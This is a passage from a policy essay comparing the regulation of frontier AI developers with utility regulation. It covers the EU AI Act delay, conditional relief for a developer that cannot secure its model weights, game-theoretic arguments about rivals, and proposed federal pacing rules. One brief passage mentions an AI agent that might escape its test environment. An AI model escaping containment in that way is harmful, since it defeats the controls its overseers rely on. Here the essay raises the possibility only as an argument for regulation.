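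The critics included more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions, which in November 2025 called the wider package of digital reforms a historic rollback of rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some of the reasons for delay but worried about its effect on people's rights, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency.

The postponement has some merits under the six terms. The EU gave its reasons in public and passed the change through its parliament. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with the later dates only as a backstop. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the duties return and nobody gains by delaying the standards.

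The EU's postponement does worse at protecting people in the meantime. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, as do the AI Act's bans, but the EU did not replace the postponed duties with lighter ones. It could have required companies to keep basic records and report serious failures, neither of which needs a finished technical standard.

Companies did not have to give anything in return for the sixteen-month delay. That is reasonable where public bodies caused it, but firms that had prepared for August 2026 got no benefit from doing so, while their slower competitors saved money. The AI Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that sells a hiring system in 2027 may therefore avoid the duties permanently if it leaves the system much as it is.

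The new dates are automatic, but the EU postponed the old ones even though they were automatic too. In July 2025, after more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman ruled one out, but the Commission proposed a delay four months later. Companies that must comply by December 2027 have good reason to wonder whether that date will hold, and some will prepare more slowly as a result. If the standards are late again, the EU would do better to bring in the duties that don't depend on them than to postpone all the duties a second time.

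### Relief for a developer that cannot secure its weights

The developer in the earlier example had promised either to protect its model's weights against the most capable states (RAND's level 5) or to stop work on the model. It had shown that nobody could yet provide such security. Holding the developer to that promise is much easier than holding Thames Water to its obligations, because the developer can stop without cutting off anything the public already depends on.

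On the figures used earlier, going ahead would cause $5 billion of expected damage, while waiting would cost the developer $3 billion, so the regulator should refuse. Interim safeguards could change that. If level 4 security, together with a strict limit on how fast data can leave the building, cut the chance of a theft from 1% to 0.2% over the period of relief, the expected damage would fall to $1 billion. Relief would then be worth considering if the claim of infeasibility has more than a one-in-three chance of being true.

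| Term | What the regulator could require |
|---|---|
| Public reasons | A published decision listing which parts of level 5 are missing and why, with the sensitive details open to a cleared outside reviewer |
| Time limit | Six months, after which the developer must apply again with new evidence |
| Interim safeguards | Level 4 security, the limit on outgoing data, and no training of a more capable successor |
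| Cost to the firm | All profit from the model during the relief |
| No gain over others | No new customers for the model while a rival is holding back a similar one |
| Automatic return | The weights go into offline storage on the last day unless the regulator has approved an extension |

The regulator could put the money into security research that every developer can use, including those that waited. It should not go to the developer's own security team, because the developer is already obliged to do that work, and paying for it with the profits would repeat the weakness of the undertakings proposed for Thames in the spring.

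Even after giving up the profit, the developer would keep some advantages. Its engineers would learn from running the model, and its customers might stay for the next one, which is why the table also includes a restriction on new customers. If that restriction proves impossible to enforce, the regulator could ban ordinary sales and allow only uses with a clear public benefit, such as finding and fixing flaws in important software.

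Returning the weights to storage also has to work without the developer's cooperation. An outside custodian could hold part of the key needed to load the weights onto new machines, and inspectors could check on the last day that no working copies remained. This would be like special administration on a small scale. The custodian would take charge of only one dangerous asset, so the government would have no large business to finance and less reason to hesitate to use the power.

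Extensions are the greatest danger. If the chance of a theft is 0.2% in each six-month period, the chance of at least one theft over five periods is

1 − 0.998^5 ≈ 1%

That is the risk the regulator refused to accept at the beginning. Each time, a developer could argue that another six months would add little risk and that stopping now would waste everything it had spent. The regulator should therefore limit the total length of relief in its first decision, before people come to rely on the model and a refusal would disrupt them.

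## Competition and other ways AI developers differ from utilities

AI developers argue that complying would be pointless if their competitors did not. Utilities rarely argue this, because a water company that cleans up a river in Kent helps Kent whatever other companies do. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it thought that falling behind less careful rivals would make the world less safe. The developer that cannot fully secure its weights could likewise say that if it withholds its model, a competitor will soon sell a similar one with weaker protection.

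A developer that argues this way admits that it could comply, so a regulator cannot settle the matter by examining the developer's budgets and engineering records. The regulator has to predict what other developers would do.

### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and need a few more months to finish a safeguard. Each can wait or release now. If they make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one releases now, it takes $4 billion of business from the other. Each model released without the safeguard adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $300 billion, which is an expected loss of $3 billion apiece. The table shows A's result and then B's, in billions of dollars.

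| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A releases now | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading developers in July.

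Suppose the disaster would also cost everyone else $1 trillion. If B releases now, A gives up $1 billion by waiting but spares the public $10 billion in expected damage. The dilemma explains why a developer doesn't want to comply alone, but it doesn't show that complying alone would do no good.

### When one developer's restraint lowers the risk

Restraint can be useless or harmful if the danger depends on who is ahead. Suppose the first developer to reach a dangerous capability causes nearly all the risk, and A is in the lead. If A continues without the safeguard, the chance of a catastrophe is 4%. If A waits, the chance depends on the size of its lead and on B.

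| What happens if A waits | Chance of catastrophe | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes the safeguard and is still first | 1% | Lowers the risk |
| B overtakes and is safer than A | 2% | Lowers the risk |
| B overtakes and is just like A | 4% | Only changes who leads |
| B overtakes and is more reckless | 8% | Raises the risk |

A's pause might also prompt B to adopt the safeguard, or a government to require it, which would bring the risk down to 1%. If p is the chance of this, a pause that lets B overtake still lowers the risk when

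p × 1% + (1 − p) × B's risk < 4%

If B is just like A, any chance of influencing others is enough, but if B is the reckless rival in the last row, p must exceed about 57%.

A developer that wants to continue development for safety's sake therefore has to show that its lead is too short to put the safeguard in place, that its rivals are more reckless, and that a pause would probably not persuade any of them to pause too. Amodei's estimate that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart supports the first point if the safeguard would take years, but not if it would take six weeks.

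The second point is harder to establish. A developer knows its own safeguards directly but knows its rivals' mostly from what they publish, and it benefits from believing that it is more careful than they are. A regulator should want every developer to undergo the same outside tests before accepting that claim.

On the third, Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and could have moved others to act, while Karnofsky doubted that it would persuade anyone. Later events partly support both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, even if no other company did. VandeHei and Allen (2026) recount in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within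 hours. The White House accord followed that month. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. One company's example seems able to draw promises from the others, but the formula requires more than promises.

Amodei describes another way a company can influence its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well spread practices that help with recruitment, but a company is less likely to copy a rival that gives up a year's sales.

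How much a rival's safeguards matter also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the developer with the weakest filter, so A's filter achieves less while B has none. But if A stops running an agent that might escape its test environment, that agent cannot escape, whatever B does. The argument about rivals is therefore a weak excuse for a developer's poor control of its internal systems.

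### Why the argument favors a common rule

Every developer can make this argument at the same time. If four companies each insist on continuing because they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. Each company that continues also gives the others more reason to do so.

The game suggests that the developers should want a rule more than an exemption. A rule that made both developers wait would raise each one's result from $4 billion to $10 billion. Exempting A would leave its result at $4 billion and would not make B wait. The regulator can test a developer's sincerity by offering it a commitment that takes effect only when its rivals accept the same one. If the developer refuses, competition was probably not its main reason for resisting.

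In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the simpler objection that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Their pauses in 2026 showed that he was right about this. But a developer in the game can ask for a rule and decline to wait alone without contradicting itself. Sacks's objection is stronger against a company that asks for a rule while neglecting precautions it could easily take.

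### Remedies that bind rivals too

The most direct remedy is to impose the same duty on every developer from the same date. In the game, an expected penalty of just over $1 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both. If the regulator caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. The date has to be the same because if B could comply six months later, it would have the advantage shown in the table when A waits alone.

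Competitors that privately agreed to hold back products could also break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this difficulty when supporting a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws urged the developers to work together, but such encouragement does not protect a company from an antitrust suit. A legal duty avoids the problem because the companies don't have to make an agreement with each other.

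Where no such law exists, developers can make commitments that take effect only when others match them. Suppose developer A promises to wait once developer B has made the same promise, and an outside body can enforce both. A loses nothing by signing, because if B never signs, A's promise never takes effect and A still earns $4 billion, and if B signs, both earn $10 billion.

With more companies, the last one to sign can block a promise that requires everyone's signature. Anthropic's current policy has a similar weakness, since one careless competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to delay. A safer commitment would keep a minimum that applies whatever rivals do, such as the protections already in use, and make only the most expensive duties depend on rivals' actions. It should also name the companies that have to match it and the outsider who decides whether they have.

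Agreements between countries are harder to enforce because no regulator can fine both sides, so each side has to be able to detect cheating and respond to it. Suppose the payoffs in the game recur every quarter, and B secretly breaks an agreement to wait. B gains $1 billion a quarter until A finds out and the agreement collapses, after which each side loses $6 billion a quarter compared with keeping it. If A takes a year to notice, B has gained $4 billion and loses more than that in the next quarter alone. So even slow verification could be enough to deter cheating for ordinary commercial advantages, but not if a year of secret work would give B a lead that A could never close.

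Evaluators inside the companies could verify compliance within one country. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Getting similar access in China would be much harder. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency but would not reveal a secret training run.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

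On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and reports that it had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

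The signatories did not ask for a slowdown at that point, and The Decoder noted that they disagreed among themselves. One OpenAI signatory opposed stopping, while another thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter still understated the danger. The modest request still makes sense, because nobody could build an international verification system in the middle of a crisis.

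Mowshowitz quotes a rough count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing. Musk did back the direction of Amodei's September essay, and SpaceX signed the White House accord. But if an agreement left out one leading developer, the others would have an excuse to leave.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law that would bind all the leading developers. Lifland (2026) quotes the details at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

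- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as the companies describe.
- A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
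- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who would let states go further in most areas and would not let compliance shield a company from liability. These terms are much stronger than those in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated, which would have let the government block only imminent dangers. Amodei wants a law because of the competition between developers: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

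Other developers took similar positions the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Public statements are easy to make, but after these, none of the three companies can easily claim that its rivals would reject any common rule.

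Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports much of the plan but thinks it would gain too little time. The group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on assumptions that favor the plan: the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. Using the same modeling, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because the company's other research continues.

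### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $24 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

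A law can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their protections. An exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do as well as on the developer's size. The government could also pay for small developers' tests, which would remove much of the fixed cost.

Some people who want regulation also distrust the companies calling for it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leader gains from any rule that keeps every company in its current place. But a power to block dangerous models would probably affect Anthropic before most of its competitors, so regulatory capture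 is unlikely to fully explain its support. The better protection against capture is for the legislature to take the companies' evidence and write the terms itself.

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had so far found little support outside Anthropic.

### Developers in other countries

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer that neither sells in the United States nor depends on American suppliers. The same competitive problem would then arise between countries, and the length of the lead would matter again. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a rule delays them by three months with each generation of models. They would still lead after two generations, but not after three, unless China also slowed down.

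Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, chiefly by controlling exports of advanced chips. Lifland doubts this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

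In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A regulator should ask the same questions of a developer that cites China as a reason for relief. Foreign competition could justify a shorter delay for a particular safeguard, but it hardly justifies leaving a model's weights poorly protected, since a foreign state might steal them.

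### Which regulatory tools the other differences affect

No regulator sets an AI developer's prices. A water company's customers fund its improvements in advance, but an AI developer pays for safeguards from its sales or its investors' money. Clawback is therefore of little use, and any reward for good performance has to come from taxpayers or other developers. But the regulator avoids the long argument over what an efficient firm would spend. Duties that apply to every developer are more useful than they are for utilities, because developers facing the same cost can all raise their prices to cover it.

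An AI developer can train its next model in another country, while a water company cannot move its pipes abroad. This weakens any licence that covers only local training. Rules based on where a company sells its models, like those in the EU's AI Act, are harder to escape, though they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the jurisdiction. A threat to leave is also less convincing from a company whose data centers took years to build.

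Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, which makes yardstick comparison (judging each firm against its peers) less useful but close supervision easier. Placing twenty evaluators in each of six companies would take 120 people, a small number for a government agency even if they are hard to recruit. Matching commitments are also more likely to work among six companies than among sixty.

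AI changes faster than utilities do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that four years earlier AI models could hardly write code, and that they now produce most of it at the leading developers. That much change could happen within a single five-year price control, so targets fixed for that long would be out of date for most of the period. Long appeals have the same weakness, because a developer could replace the disputed model before the appeal body ruled. An AI regulator needs automatic expiry dates and triggers written in advance, and the safeguards should stay in force during an appeal.

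The harm an AI developer causes may be irreversible. A water company that has too many leaks one year can make up for it by doing better the next, but a developer can't make up for a stolen model that helps someone start a pandemic. Penalties per incident and undertakings to put things right afterwards are therefore less effective for AI developers than for utilities. This strengthens the case for requiring permission before a developer trains or uses a dangerous model.

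A regulator can hold back a new AI model without cutting off anything the public already relies on. It therefore has less need to grant relief than a utility regulator does, and its threats to block a release are more believable. But it has to apply the same test to similar models from rivals, or customers will switch to those.

### How good is the comparison?

The best argument for comparing AI developers with utilities is that in both industries, a firm that knows far more than its regulator says it cannot do what it promised, and gains if the regulator believes it. Assessing South East Water's claim about interruptions meant asking what the company had spent, when it had prepared and what a similar neighbor had achieved. None of those questions depends on the company being a monopoly. The utility cases also include warnings, such as Southern Water's artificial passes and the Latin American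 contracts that companies reopened within two years. AI developers have the same opportunities for such conduct, and outsiders can see less of what they do.

The strongest argument against regulating AI developers like utilities is that utility regulation depends on repetition. Ofwat can set a leakage target too high, watch seventeen companies for five years and correct the mistake at the next review, without interrupting the water supply. An AI regulator may have no comparable record to learn from and may be unable to correct its first serious mistake. Nuclear regulation may be a closer model, because its regulators cannot wait for accidents to find out whether a safeguard works. Water regulation also has no way to deal with a rival that makes one firm's effort worthless, because it has never faced that problem.

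This objection is a strong reason not to copy Ofwat's formulas, which need years of data and a company that cannot move elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to reject the methods appeal bodies use to test a firm's excuses, because the CMA and the American courts developed those methods for disputes in which the evidence was incomplete and the firm held most of it.
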